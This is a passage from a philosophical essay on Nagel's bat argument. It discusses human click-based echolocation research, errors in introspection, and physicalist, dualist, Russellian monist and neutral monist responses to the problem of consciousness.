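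Simmons's bats behaved differently when an echo arrived a ten-thousandth of a second later, but this doesn't show that they experienced the difference. People with blindsight can also behave differently depending on where a light appears, while insisting that they see nothing. We know, or at least believe, that they lack the experience because they tell us, but we can't ask a bat. Training a bat to go to one target when it hears an echo and to another when it doesn't wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only teach the bat another response to echoes.

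Grinde, another contributor to the discussion of Ristau's article, observes that most scientists now accept that some animals are conscious but disagree about which. Unconscious processes are faster and use less energy, so natural selection would have favoured them for many tasks. Grinde suggests that consciousness probably arose to help with complex decisions, where feelings let an animal compare very different outcomes, such as a meal and an injury. If so, a bat's split-second turn towards a moth might be unconscious even though its hunger is conscious. That would fit Allen-Hermanson's point that a bat could have other experiences without its sonar being conscious, although he doubts that this is the case.

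Ristau describes three kinds of evidence that Griffin hoped would help. Scientists could look in animals for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness in people, observe how flexibly animals deal with new problems, and study their communication as a possible "window" on their minds. Using any of this evidence requires assuming that the signs of experience in humans mean the same in other species. This is reasonable for other mammals, which share much of our brain structure and most of our evolutionary history. Nagel relied on the same assumption when he took for granted that bats have experience. It supports the belief that bats are conscious, but does not explain why any brain activity should be conscious.

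Allen-Hermanson distinguishes the question of which creatures are conscious from the question of what their experience is like. He thinks science can contribute to both, but that brain research has not turned either into a question that experiments could settle. Dawkins, for instance, thinks that sonar is probably like seeing, while Allen-Hermanson thinks it is a form of hearing. They could agree about every echo delay a bat can detect and still disagree about this. Simmons's evidence that bats retain the timing of echoes may favour hearing, but only if the way a bat's brain handles a signal tells us how the signal seems to the bat. Allen-Hermanson instead draws on the experiences of people who have learned to echolocate, which are odd but auditory.

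## What human echolocators show

Nagel suggested in his eighth note that someone who knew what blind people's sonar is like might "by extension" roughly imagine the bat's. This fits badly with his main text, where he says that bat sonar does not work like any sense we possess. If some people already have a kind of sonar, and others can acquire it, we can ask how close it brings them to imagining the bat's experience.

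### How people find things by clicking

An expert echolocator usually clicks by pulling the tongue quickly backwards and down from the roof of the mouth. The click lasts three to ten thousandths of a second and is strongest at about 2 to 4 kHz, the top octave of a piano. The echo from an object a metre away starts to arrive just after the click ends. Its delay and loudness help the listener judge distance, and differences between the sounds at the two ears help with direction. The echo's pitch and timbre give information about the object's material.

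Many blind people echolocate to some extent. In *Perceived sound localization abilities in blind individuals*, a 2026 survey, 66% of blind respondents called themselves echolocators, though those who had lost their sight later in life were less likely to.

Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind people who had used clicks every day for more than three years. They could detect a change of 3 centimetres in the distance of a disc half a metre away, and of 7 centimetres at a metre and a half. At close range they were nearly as precise as Simmons's bats, which could detect differences of one to three centimetres. The participants clicked more often and more loudly when the echoes were weak.

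But a bat's sonar picks up much finer detail. A sound wave is about 11 centimetres long at 3 kHz and about 4 millimetres long at a horseshoe bat's 83 kHz. Objects much smaller than the wavelength return very little echo, so a person can find a lamp post by clicking but is unlikely to find a moth. Bats also call much faster. Researchers who imitate human echolocation in the laboratory play one or two clicks a second, whereas the big brown bats in the narrow corridor called more than thirty times a second.

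### What happens in the brain, and what training changes

*Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation in Early and Late Blind Echolocation Experts* (2011), by Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale, reports brain scans of two blind experts and two sighted men of similar ages. One expert had lost his eyes at 13 months and the other had gone blind at age 14. Both relied on clicks to hike, ride mountain bikes and play basketball. Because the experts could not click in the scanner without moving their heads, the researchers recorded their clicks and echoes elsewhere, using microphones in the experts' ears, and played the recordings back during the scan.

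The researchers made some of the recordings outdoors, with the experts standing in front of a tree, a car or a lamp post. They compared these with versions that had the same clicks and background noise but no echoes. In both experts, the faint echoes produced extra activity in the part of the visual cortex that first handles signals from the eyes in sighted people. The echoes made no measurable difference in the experts' auditory cortex, or anywhere in the brains of the sighted men. In the man who had been blind since infancy, each side of the visual cortex responded more to echoes from the opposite side of space, as it does to light in sighted people.

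Expert echolocators often say that they "see" an object, or that the researcher Santani Teng is "showing" it to them, as he told Public Radio East in *Be like a bat sound can show you the way* (2013). This wording does little to show that they see with sound, because "see" is the ordinary English word for noticing something at a distance, and people who have never seen anything learn it like everybody else. The involvement of the visual cortex does not show it either. In blind people this area often takes on other functions, and Thaler and colleagues think that in echolocation it may be doing spatial calculations on signals that the auditory areas have already processed.

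I find the reports of the two sighted men more informative. After some practice, they could tell recordings made with a moving head from recordings made with a still one. In the moving-head recordings, the experts heard a surface in motion. The sighted men said they perceived no movement and had relied on a slightly more regular rhythm in the clicks. They could also tell recordings with echoes from recordings without, but they could say only that the two sounded "somehow different". They heard no tree or car. So a person can listen to the same recordings as an expert, and even sort them correctly, without perceiving what the expert perceives. Blindsight raised a similar doubt about bats that can tell two echoes apart.

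Practice can narrow the gap. In *Human click-based echolocation* (2021), Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, to echolocate in 20 sessions over ten weeks. They also tested seven blind experts for comparison. The sighted learners, and the blind learners with some remaining vision, wore blindfolds for the tests. The learners judged which of two discs was larger and how a plank was tilted, and tried to find their way through virtual mazes made from recorded echoes.

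| Task | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of two discs (chance 50%) | 54% correct | 79% correct |
| Tilt of a plank (chance 25%) | 38% correct | 69% correct |
| Time to finish a maze | 119 seconds | 48 seconds (session 14) |

When the learners compared the discs without clicking, they did no better than chance even at the end, so the improvement came from using clicks. The blind learners had no advantage over the sighted ones, who did better on some measures, perhaps because they were younger. Three months later, all the blind learners said they got around more easily, and 83% reported more independence and well-being.

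Norman, Hartley and Thaler scanned the same 26 people before and after the training (*Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, 2024). When the blind and sighted learners were analysed together, their primary visual cortex responded more strongly to echoes after training. Thaler told Simon Makin of *Scientific American* that she suspects this area uses information from several senses to understand space. If she is right, a sighted adult's brain may already have much of what it needs to echolocate.

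Ten weeks of training is not enough to make someone an expert, though, and experts vary widely in skill. García-Lázaro and Teng (2026), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*, tested four blind experts and 21 untrained sighted people. The participants heard artificial clicks with echoes from a simulated object a metre away, and said whether it was to their left or right. Three experts, all blind from birth or infancy, were right 99.5%, 93% and 88% of the time. The sighted group scored 52%, close to chance. The fourth expert had gone blind at 14 and taught echolocation to others, but he scored only 56.5%. The experiment may not have suited him, because he couldn't make his own clicks or move his head to explore. The late-blind man in the 2011 experiments also located a pole much less precisely from recordings than from his own live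 clicks.

Two of the three best experts became more precise with more clicks. After two clicks, one of them could place an object to within about 8 degrees, and each further click improved this by about 0.6 degrees, up to eight clicks. The clicks in a series were identical, so the later ones only gave him more chances to hear the same echo. His brain activity was also more consistent with adding up the evidence from all the clicks than with waiting for one good echo. Researchers learned this fairly detailed fact about how a scene takes shape for an echolocator without being able to echolocate as he does.

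### Being wrong about one's own sonar

Before the 1940s, many blind people who could avoid obstacles said they felt the obstacles on their faces. Psychologists called this "facial vision". According to a review by Kolarik and colleagues, a writer in 1941 listed fourteen competing theories of it, some of them occult.

Psychologists at Cornell University asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk up to a large board and stop just short of it. The blind participants could do this from the start, and the sighted ones did about as well after roughly thirty attempts. When the experimenters played noise into their ears, all of them walked into the board every time. In related experiments, covering the face with cloth but leaving the ears free made little difference, which showed that the participants had been detecting the board by hearing. One of the two blind men in the first study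 had been sure that he was using sensations in his forehead and that sound only distracted him. He changed his mind after a long series of trials and several collisions.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon think most of us make a similar mistake. In *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* (2000), they argue that sighted people echolocate all the time, that there is something it is like to do so, and that people are "often grossly mistaken" about it. They expanded the argument in *Human Echolocation* (2009). Its first step is that ordinary people can echolocate, as the Cornell studies and several later ones show. In 2007, for instance, blindfolded people did better than chance at telling triangles, squares and circles apart by sound.

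The second step is that we have auditory experiences of silent things. If you close your eyes, repeat a syllable and move a hand towards your mouth and away again, the sound changes, and you seem to hear how near the hand is. One company's practice room for musicians can imitate the acoustics of a concert hall, and people who walk into it tend to glance up to see whether the ceiling is unusually high. Yet most people deny that they can hear silent objects. Schwitzgebel and Gordon conclude that these people are wrong about their own experience as well as their abilities.

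A critic could say that people who deny experiencing echolocation are wrong only about a word. Someone who doesn't know the word "timbre" may deny hearing it, though he knows that a flute and a trumpet sound different. Schwitzgebel and Gordon answer that this person would not be surprised to find that he can hear the difference, whereas people are surprised to find that they can hear their own hands. They also doubt that learning about echolocation creates the experience, because it seems familiar once noticed and because people who change their minds say that they had been mistaken before.

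The objection I find most serious is that we may hear only the things that make sounds and infer the rest. If somebody throws a blanket over the head of a person talking behind you, you hear the voice change, but you don't seem to hear the blanket. Schwitzgebel and Gordon reply that there is no sharp line between things that make sounds and things that modify them, since a steel bookcase rings when you clap beside it. They also point out that we see objects that merely reflect light. This shows that we could hear silent objects, but not that we usually do. The sighted men in the 2011 experiments sorted echoes correctly while reporting no object and no movement, as the critic would expect. But in *Compression may be a general tendency of auditory distance judgments*, a 2025 study, all the blindfolded novices said they could hear whether a board was in front of them, and they were right 78%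 of the time. Even so, they may have heard only a difference the board made, and not the board itself.

Schwitzgebel shares some of these doubts. When he tried the experiment with shapes, he got nine out of ten right, but he could not decide whether a square sounded distinctive to him. His uncertainty is awkward for his argument, but it also illustrates his main claim that people are poor judges of their own experience.

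Facial-vision reports contain two claims that are easy to confuse. A man who says "I detect the wall by pressure on my face" is claiming both that he detects it by pressure and that detecting it feels like pressure. The Cornell experiments refuted the first claim, but the second may be true. In 2000 Schwitzgebel and Gordon thought the second unlikely. By 2009 they were less sure, because Gordon had begun to feel such pressure occasionally and a 1986 study had found that many people still report it after learning that they are using their ears. Another researcher interviewed eight blind people at length and concluded that theirs was a distinct kind of experience, a sense that something is there or that a space is open, rather than hearing or pressure.

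At least some of these people must be describing their experience badly, unless the same skill feels very different to different people. Either way, having an experience does not guarantee an accurate account of it. Nagel can accept this, since he says in another note that we are not infallible about our experience, and his argument doesn't require us to be. But it does make the testimony of an imaginary talking bat less useful as evidence, because the bat might sincerely tell us that it feels moths as a pressure on its wings and be wrong.

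### How far this gets us towards the bat

These experiments undermine any version of the bat argument, such as Kind's reconstruction, that starts from the claim that humans can't experience anything like sonar. The results fit Nagel's note better, since a sighted adult can move some way towards the bat's point of view in ten weeks.

It is hard to say how closely a human echolocator's experience resembles a bat's, because that depends on what makes two experiences alike. Gordon suspects that the content of a perception matters more than the sense that delivers it. If so, a blind cyclist who detects a wall by its echo may have an experience quite like that of a bat near the same wall. If the way the brain processes the sound matters more, the two experiences may be only slightly alike, since the cyclist's visual cortex seems to help process the echoes and nobody has shown that a bat's does.

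A human echolocator who extrapolates from her own experience to a bat's may get it wrong, because a change of degree can produce a new kind of experience. She might imagine her own sonar with thirty clicks a second instead of two, and with details as small as a moth. But photographs shown at two a second look like a slide show, and at twenty-four a second we see people move. Someone who had only watched slide shows could hardly be expected to imagine a film. The echolocator also can't check her guess, because she can't compare it with the bat's experience.

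None of this shows that a *description* could give anyone access to the bat's experience. Norman's learners came to know what echolocation is like by doing it. They clicked for about forty hours or more, and when they walked outside, their instructors encouraged them to touch things to find out what they were hearing. García-Lázaro and Teng specify the sounds their experts heard to within a fraction of a millisecond, but a reader can understand every figure and still have no idea what the experts experienced. Even the sighted people who heard those sounds could not use them.

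Nagel would predict this, and a physicalist can accept it too. She can say, with Lewis, that the learners gained an ability, or, with Loar, that they gained a new concept of a brain process the scans had already identified. The experiments show how people come to know what sonar is like, but nobody has tested whether someone who knew everything about an echolocator's brain could work out what it is like without clicking.

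## Whether a wider idea of the physical would include experience

Before the discovery of nuclear fusion, nobody could explain how the sun had shone for so long. Perhaps physicists have likewise not yet discovered what explains why an echo feels like anything to a bat. If so, Nagel showed only that experience does not fit into the physics of his time, and a complete physics might include it.

It is hard to say what would fulfil this hope. If physicists added pain to their list of the world's basic ingredients, next to mass and charge, they might have shown that pain is physical, or only changed what they call physics.

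### What "physical" could mean

Hempel's dilemma, named after the philosopher Carl Hempel, is a difficulty for anyone who says that everything is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) gives its usual form. If "physical" means "described by today's physics", physicalism is false, because hardly anyone believes that today's physics is complete. If it means "described by the final physics", physicalists may be right but have told us very little, because nobody knows what the final physics will contain, and it might include feelings. So someone who claims that the final physics will include experience may be claiming only that finished science will leave nothing out.

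Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, argues that today's physics is good enough to define "physical" in debates about the mind. Physicists will revise their theories, but they already understand the conditions in which brains work well, unlike those inside a black hole. If this is right, physicalists have a usable definition, but they have to give up the hope that a future discovery in physics will explain experience.

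The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to defining the physical as whatever the true physics describes. Medieval scholars thought that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has given it a quality called impetus. Impetus doesn't exist, but if it did, it would surely be physical. Defining the physical as whatever is not mental doesn't work either. Vitalists believed that plants contain a special life force, which would have been neither mental nor, most people would say, physical.

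In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel’s dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) claims to avoid both sides of the dilemma. Gyenis defines physicalism as the thesis that the empirical structure of today's special sciences, such as biology, depends on that of both today's physics and future physics. This may give physicalists something definite to defend, but it is not obvious that any of today's sciences describes what an echo is like for a bat. The dilemma gives dualists little advantage, since *Hempel's dilemma not only for physicalism* argues that it applies equally to their theories.

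Nagel did not define "physical" in 1974, but in the last note to the essay he set one condition: "whatever else may be said of the physical, it has to be objective". He allowed that scientists might one day count mental phenomena as physical in their own right, but only if they found an objective character in them. He thought it more likely that the basic terms of a successful theory would be neither clearly mental nor clearly physical.

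Under this condition, whether the physicists who add pain to their list have made it physical depends on whether a Martian who couldn't feel pain could understand the new entry as well as we do. If he could, the physicists would have discovered an objective side to pain, something Nagel thought nobody yet knew how to do. If he couldn't, adding pain to the list would not have made it physical. In *The Psychophysical Nexus* (2002), Nagel doubts that new concepts in physics will help by themselves, because scientists introduce them to explain the objective order of things in space and time.

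Something could be objective without being physical, such as a life force that any species could measure. But Nagel needs only the claim that everything physical is objective. That claim is enough to show that physicalists can't answer him just by pointing out that physics is unfinished.

### The zombie argument

Most of the proposals for a wider theory respond to an argument about zombies, the imaginary creatures that are physically just like conscious ones but have no experience. A zombie bat would shriek, chase a moth and catch it, and its neurons would fire exactly as an ordinary bat's do, but there would be nothing it was like for it to hear the echo. The argument runs as follows:

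1. We can conceive of zombies.
2. Whatever we can conceive of is possible.
3. So zombies are possible.
4. If physicalism is true, zombies are impossible.
5. So physicalism is false.

Step 4 holds because physicalists think that the physical facts settle everything else without the help of special laws.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, G. F. Stout described a world of this kind in 1931, where human bodies build bridges, speak in Parliament and argue about materialism, but nobody experiences anything. Stout found this incredible and used it to argue against the view that experience has no effects. In the 1970s Robert Kirk used zombies to attack physicalism, though he now argues that nobody can coherently conceive of them. David Chalmers gave the argument its most systematic form in 1996.

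The argument depends heavily on what "conceive" means. A schoolboy may think he can conceive of pi being a ratio of two whole numbers, but mathematicians have proved that it isn't. To avoid such cases, defenders of the argument usually say that we can conceive of something only if no amount of reasoning alone could rule it out. This requirement makes step 2 easier to believe but step 1 harder.

Chalmers supports step 1 by asking you to imagine that tiny people disable your brain and take over its work, each doing the job of one neuron and signalling the others by phone. The whole system might be conscious, but saying that it isn't doesn't seem to involve a contradiction. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why putting the neurons back would create one. Daniel Dennett replies that people who claim to imagine zombies haven't imagined them in enough detail. He thinks consciousness consists of many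 abilities to handle information, so anyone who really imagined a creature with all of them would have imagined a conscious one.

Keith Frankish and others use the same reasoning against the zombie argument. An *anti-zombie* is a physical duplicate of you that is conscious because of its physical properties alone. This too seems conceivable, so by step 2 it is possible. If it is possible, your physical properties are enough to make a creature conscious, and a zombie with the same properties is impossible. The two arguments can't both be right, so a defender of zombies has to say that we can't conceive of anti-zombies. That seems hard to show without already assuming that physical properties are not enough, so I don't think the zombie argument can settle the matter.

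Even so, the zombie argument shows that nothing in our present concept of a neuron implies that there is anything it is like to have one. Chalmers accepts the argument and concludes that experience is something beyond the physical facts. Russellian monists and Daniel Stoljar suspect instead that when we imagine a zombie, we include only some of the physical facts.

### Basic laws for experience

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) proposes fundamental laws linking physical states to experiences. Like the most basic laws of physics, these would not be derived from anything deeper. Zombies could exist only in a world without these laws. One principle he defends, "organizational invariance", is that any two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same kind of experience. On this principle, an echo would still seem the same to a bat if silicon chips took over the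 work of its neurons one by one.

The main objection is that such experiences seem to cause nothing, like the qualia that Jackson defended in 1982. If physical events fully explain why you pull a burnt hand away and shout, the pain contributes nothing to either. It doesn't even contribute to your saying that it hurts, which your zombie twin would also say for the same reasons.

Chalmers answers that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. He thinks this can justify our beliefs about them even if the experiences don't explain why we hold those beliefs. Kirk objects that attending to a pain, comparing it with another and remembering it later are all processes with causes and effects, and a quality without effects could take no part in them. A dualist could say instead that pain does move the hand, but then some events in the brain would have no sufficient physical cause. According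 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that appears to conflict with the evidence.

A theory with these laws would not be physicalist, even if physicists discovered them. The physical facts about a bat would *fix* what an echo is like only together with the extra laws. A human zoologist who knew the laws probably also couldn't *derive* what the echo is like. One of the laws would have to mention the bat's experience. If that law described the experience only as "the experience that goes with such-and-such activity in the brain", she would learn nothing about what the experience is like, and if it used a concept that only bats can have, she would not understand it.

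### What has the structure that physicists describe

Physicists describe an electron by what it does. They define its mass by how it accelerates when a force acts on it, and its charge by how it attracts and repels other things. The rules of chess similarly specify how a bishop moves, but not what it is made of. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell concluded that physicists discover the structure of the world but not the nature of whatever has that structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* describes a family of theories built on this idea. Russellian monists believe that hidden properties of matter, often called quiddities, underlie mass, charge and the rest, and also help to make up consciousness.

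The physicist Arthur Eddington gave a reason for connecting the physical with experience in 1928. He said that physics consists of "pointer readings", such as the position of a needle on a dial, and leaves out what lies behind them. He thought he knew something about what lies behind the readings in one case, his own brain, because he was conscious. He suggested that the rest of nature might have a similar background.

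Some Russellian monists are panpsychists, who think the quiddities are themselves very simple experiences. Others think there is nothing it is like to have a single quiddity, but that quiddities make up experiences when arranged in the right way. According to Howell (2014), the approach is attractive because traditional physicalism seems unable to account for consciousness, and dualists have trouble explaining how consciousness can cause anything. If the properties that make up pain also underlie the charges that move your muscles, then pain is among the physical causes of the movement.

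Russellian monists who count quiddities as physical can also answer the zombie argument. They can say that when we imagine a zombie bat, we copy the structure of a real bat but leave out the quiddities. Such a creature may be possible, but it is not a complete physical duplicate. They can give a similar reply about Jackson's Mary, who learned all of physics in a black-and-white room. Her textbooks left out the quiddities, so she did not know every physical fact.

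The most serious objection is the combination problem. William James pointed out in 1890 that it seems possible for no further subject of experience to exist, however many subjects you bring together. If every electron in a bat's brain had a faint experience of its own, this would not explain why the bat has one. Theories on which individual quiddities are not experiences face a similar problem, since any arrangement of them seems possible without experience. Defenders reply that experiences may have parts we don't notice. A flavour can seem simple even when it is a mixture of sweet, sour and salty. But one person already has all of those tastes, so the example doesn't explain how separate things could combine into one person's experience.

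Howell doubts that the theory solves the problem about causes. Suppose one quiddity underlies negative charge in our world and a different one does in another world. Electrons in both worlds would move in exactly the same way, so the quiddities seem to be "just along for the causal ride". Some Russellian monists reply that a cause doesn't have to be the only thing that could have produced its effect. Others deny that anything else could have underlain negative charge.

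Quiddities are not physical if the only physical properties are those that physical theory describes, but they are physical if any property of ordinary physical objects such as rocks counts. Alter and Coleman discuss a physicalist version of the theory in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*. Morris (2016, *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*) thinks that a physicalist should probably still object, because even properties that underlie the whole physical world could in a sense exist specially for the sake of experience.

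Nagel's condition makes the physicalist version difficult to defend. Critics ask why Mary could not read about quiddities in her room and still be surprised by the tomato. One reply is that nobody could fully state the facts about quiddities in the colourless language of objective science. But if a reader needs particular experiences to understand these facts, they are not objective, so for Nagel they are not physical. If a reader doesn't need them, Mary could have learned the facts from her books, and we still have to explain why the tomato would surprise her. On either version, quiddities and structure together could fix what an echo is like, and somebody who fully grasped both could perhaps derive it, though no human zoologist is in a position to do so.

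### Facts we may not know

Stoljar argues that we probably don't know all the physical facts that matter to consciousness. If we don't, we can't properly conceive of a creature that shares all of them with us but has no experience. His suggestion doesn't depend on any particular view of what the missing facts are.

An example of Nagel's shows how ignorance can make something impossible seem possible. Before modern chemistry, people knew that a flame soon goes out in a small sealed jar, but they could imagine it burning on. Once we know that fire is rapid oxidation, we can see that the flame must use up the oxygen and go out. If Stoljar is right, a zombie is like the flame that burns on, and some fact about the brain, which need not be a fact about experience, would show us that zombies are impossible.

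Physicalists could use this defence too easily. Nagel observes that we are certain the number 379 has no parents, and we don't worry that biologists might prove us wrong. Anyone who says that we can't imagine a solution only because we are ignorant should give some reason to think so. Stoljar can reply that we obviously have more to learn about brains, but not about whether numbers have parents. We would still like to know what kind of fact could help. We seem no more likely to learn what an echo is like from another fact about how something moves or what it causes than from the facts we already have. Stoljar can fairly reply that we shouldn't trust our impressions about undiscovered facts, but then we can't yet check whether he is right.

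If the missing facts were objective, Stoljar's theory would count as physical even by Nagel's standard. A complete physical account of a bat would then determine what an echo is like for the bat, and a zoologist might be able to derive this from the account. Stoljar's proposal would give the physicalist more than any other discussed here, but Stoljar also explains the least about how it could be true.

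### Nagel's third kind of concept

Nagel published his own proposal at length in 2000, revised it in 2002 and shortened it for a lecture that appears in the 2024 edition. He is a dualist about concepts, holding that our concepts of pain and of a brain process differ in kind and that we can describe a zombie without contradicting ourselves. But he suspects that pain and the brain process are inseparable aspects of one thing for which we have no concept yet. Philosophers call this kind of view neutral monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism*, its defenders hold that reality is ultimately all of one kind, neither mental nor physical.

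The concept of a number conflicts with the idea that the number 379 was born. The concepts of pain and a brain process don't conflict in this way, but we can't see any connection between the two from the concepts alone. Nagel thinks we mistake our failure to see a connection for evidence that there is none. He considers zombies almost certainly impossible, because what happens in the mind depends so closely on what happens in the brain.

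He compares the missing concept to one that physicists found for gases. If you heat a sealed bottle of air, the pressure inside rises with the temperature. People could once have thought that these were two separate properties which happened to rise together. But temperature depends on how energetically the molecules move, and pressure comes from the same molecules hitting the walls. In the simplest model of a gas, the two quantities are:

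- temperature = (2/3) × average energy of motion of a molecule ÷ Boltzmann's constant
- pressure = (2/3) × number of molecules per unit of volume × average energy of motion of a molecule

The average energy appears in both lines, and the number of molecules per unit of volume stays the same in a sealed bottle, so the pressure has to rise when the temperature does. Warming the air from 27°C to 57°C, or from 300 to 330 degrees above absolute zero, raises its absolute temperature and its pressure by a tenth each.

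Nagel wants a concept that would do for pain and brain processes what molecular motion does for temperature and pressure. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. We can picture how moving molecules make up a gas because both are in space, but no such picture connects neurons with a feeling. Nor can we get the concept by just combining two existing ones. As he says in 2002, we have the concept of a ham sandwich, but bread can exist without ham. A new concept would show a real unity only if it belonged to a theory that explained both the feeling and the brain process, and preferably other things as well.

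Thirst shows more clearly what he has in mind. Dehydration normally makes you thirsty, and thirst makes you drink. But both connections depend on other parts of the body. Detectors have to register the volume of your blood and the concentration of the fluid around your cells, and nerves and muscles have to bring the glass to your mouth. A surgeon could in principle stimulate your brain so that you felt thirsty without being dehydrated, or paralyse you so that you felt thirsty but couldn't drink.

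Suppose we trace the causes of thirst inwards from the detectors and its effects back from the muscles. Nagel thinks we will reach a central state that by its nature has certain immediate effects in the brain, just as anything that weighs a pound must move a working scale. He suggests that thirst is how this state feels from the inside. A physiologist's description of it would be correct but incomplete. The feeling and the brain state would be two sides of a single state, so neither would cause the other, and the thirst itself would make you drink.

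Nagel and the functionalists both start from what thirst does, but functionalists say that this is what thirst is, while Nagel uses it only to identify the state. In the same way, we recognise water as the liquid that fills rivers and falls as rain, but that isn't what makes it water. Nagel also denies that he is a panpsychist. He calls panpsychism "dualism all the way down" because it gives even the smallest things a mental side and a physical side. His basic ingredients would be neither mental nor physical, and he leaves open whether they exist in atoms or only in brains.

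Nagel still has to explain how the basic ingredients combine into one mind, which is known as the combination problem. He finds some encouragement in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. Each half then seems to support its own consciousness, which suggests that an ordinary mind has parts. But dividing a mind into smaller minds doesn't explain how to build one from things that aren't minds. Nagel says that would take "a completely new theory of composition".

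In 2002 Nagel wrote that his position is "certainly not a form of physicalism", which counts against Tümkaya's suggestion that he has remained a physicalist of an unusual kind. On Nagel's view, the physical facts about a bat would still fix its experience, since nothing could be in exactly the same physical state without having the same experience. So a theory can hold that physical facts fix experience without being physicalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. If Socrates exists, then so does the set whose only member is Socrates, but a set is a very different kind of thing from a man.

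A zoologist with Nagel's finished theory could work out that a bat has experiences, and perhaps describe their structure, but Nagel does not expect her to grasp everything about experiences she can't have or imagine, such as the bat's experience of an echo. So the theory would include more than a physical theory does without conveying the experience to her.

### What evidence could support Nagel's proposal

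Nagel ends the 2024 version with what he calls "a large caveat". Suppose scientists could explain everything from dehydration to drinking equally well with physical concepts and laws alone. Then, he says, we would lack sufficient reason to think his monism more likely than property dualism, with laws by which the brain produces experiences that have no effects. His theory therefore depends on consciousness, or something more basic that implies it, being essential to explaining behaviour.

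The comparison with gases shows why he might want this condition. Physicists had reason to believe in molecules partly because molecules explained gas pressure. If something else had explained the pressure just as well, that reason would have disappeared. Similarly, if ordinary neuroscience fully explains why you drink, we don't need a new kind of state to explain that physical behavior.

In 2002, however, Nagel had said almost the opposite. He thought it "dangerously strong" to deny that physics and chemistry could explain what a conscious creature's body does. He expected his theory to leave purely physical explanations as they were and also explain why the physical events go with experiences. On that view, we would have reason to accept the theory only by considering the mental and physical facts together.

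Scientists could meet the stricter condition of 2024 by tracing the signals in a thirsty animal and finding a step that known physics and chemistry could not explain, even with complete information about the cells involved. A step that was merely too complicated to predict, like next month's weather, would not count. As far as anyone knows, there is no such step. If someone found one, a dualist could say that a separate feeling of thirst had acted on the neurons. Nagel would still need to show that the feeling and the brain state could not exist without each other, so the discovery alone would not favour his theory over every kind of dualism.

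Better evidence would be a theory that made the connection intelligible and led to discoveries. It might start from people's reports of thirst and predict how an untested change in the brain would alter the feeling. Many successful predictions of this kind would be impressive, but a dualist could write down laws that gave the same predictions. Nagel's theory would be better only if it explained why those laws could not have been different, as the movement of molecules explains why pressure rises with temperature. Nagel seems to allow for this when he says that "perhaps" it would be enough if the best explanation required his unified states. I think this form of the condition is more promising because it doesn't require physics to fail inside the brain.

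Nagel recommends starting with feelings such as pain, hunger and thirst, which are closely tied to behaviour. He cites Mark Solms, who argues in *The Hidden Spring* that such feelings are the core of consciousness, and that perception becomes conscious only when it serves them. If Solms is right, scientists looking for the connection between a bat's brain and its experience should study its hunger before its sonar.

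## Describing experience by its structure

Nagel ended his 1974 essay by proposing that we set the brain aside for a while and look for descriptions of experiences that even creatures unable to have those experiences could understand. He called this project objective phenomenology. It was more modest than the theory he later hoped for, and he later counted the findings about bat sonar among the kind of results he had in mind.

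Nagel thought we could begin with human beings, by developing concepts that would explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. Comparisons between the senses, such as saying that red is like the sound of a trumpet, would not help much, as anyone who has seen red and heard a trumpet knows. He had more hope for the "structural features of perception". A blind person can understand, for instance, that orange comes between red and yellow, or that things look less distinct in the corner of the eye. Nagel expected such explanations to reach "a blank wall eventually", because even a good description of structure would leave something out. But he thought features we could describe in this way might be easier to explain in terms of the brain.

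In *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary*, Atkins (2013) uses ideas from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to defend the trumpet comparison, arguing that seeing scarlet and hearing a trumpet's blare have the same structure. If so, a blind person can learn something true about scarlet from the comparison, though it still doesn't enable her to imagine the colour.

### What any conscious creature could understand

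Lee's *Objective Phenomenology* is the fullest defence of Nagel's proposal. Lee defines a point of view as a set of capacities for experience. Yours lets you see red and smell cinnamon, but not feel what it is like to curl a tentacle. A fact is objective if understanding it doesn't require any particular capacities for experience. Intelligence doesn't count as one of these capacities. If it did, the facts of algebra would be subjective, because mice can't understand them. We can also understand a fact without being able to discover it. For example, we know what it would be for the universe to contain a prime number of electrons, although nobody could count them.

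Most facts about experience are not objective in this sense. Our concepts of experiences draw on our own experiences, as Nagel said of imagination. Lee allows that we can extend and combine these concepts, but not enough to conceive of a completely different kind of experience.

Lee thinks that structural facts are an exception. Lee defines a structural fact as the fact that something is an experience with a certain structure, leaving out its particular quality. Structure here means whatever a formal model could capture completely, such as the number of parts an experience has or the number of ways in which a group of experiences can vary. To understand such a fact, we need the concept of experience, which any conscious creature could in principle get from its own experience, and structural concepts, which we already use in mathematics and physics. We don't need to have had an experience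 with that structure. Mathematicians understand spaces with a trillion dimensions, although human experience presumably has far fewer.

Suppose we learn that some of an alien's experiences vary in exactly the ways our colours do, while others vary in seven independent ways. We would have no idea how either kind seems to the alien, but we would have learned something substantial about both. Lee responds to the complaint that this description is incomplete by arguing that a list of an experience's qualities would be incomplete too if it didn't say how they were arranged. Physics may also describe only structure, and few people think it is trivial for that reason.

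Although a human could understand the structural facts about a bat's experience, Lee doubts that anyone could derive them from the physical facts. Lee thinks that even if we knew everything physical about a creature, and knew that it was conscious, we could not rule out either of two hypotheses: that its experience has no parts and varies in a single way, or that it has many parts and varies in ten ways.

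This takes for granted that there is a gap between physical facts and experience. Many researchers would try to close it by assuming that experiences have the same structure as the brain activity behind them. Kleiner (2024) argues in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* that this assumption needs a justification it doesn't yet have.

### Maps of similarity

The best-developed descriptions of this kind are quality spaces, which map experiences so that similar ones lie close together. The familiar map of colours has three dimensions, for hue, saturation and brightness.

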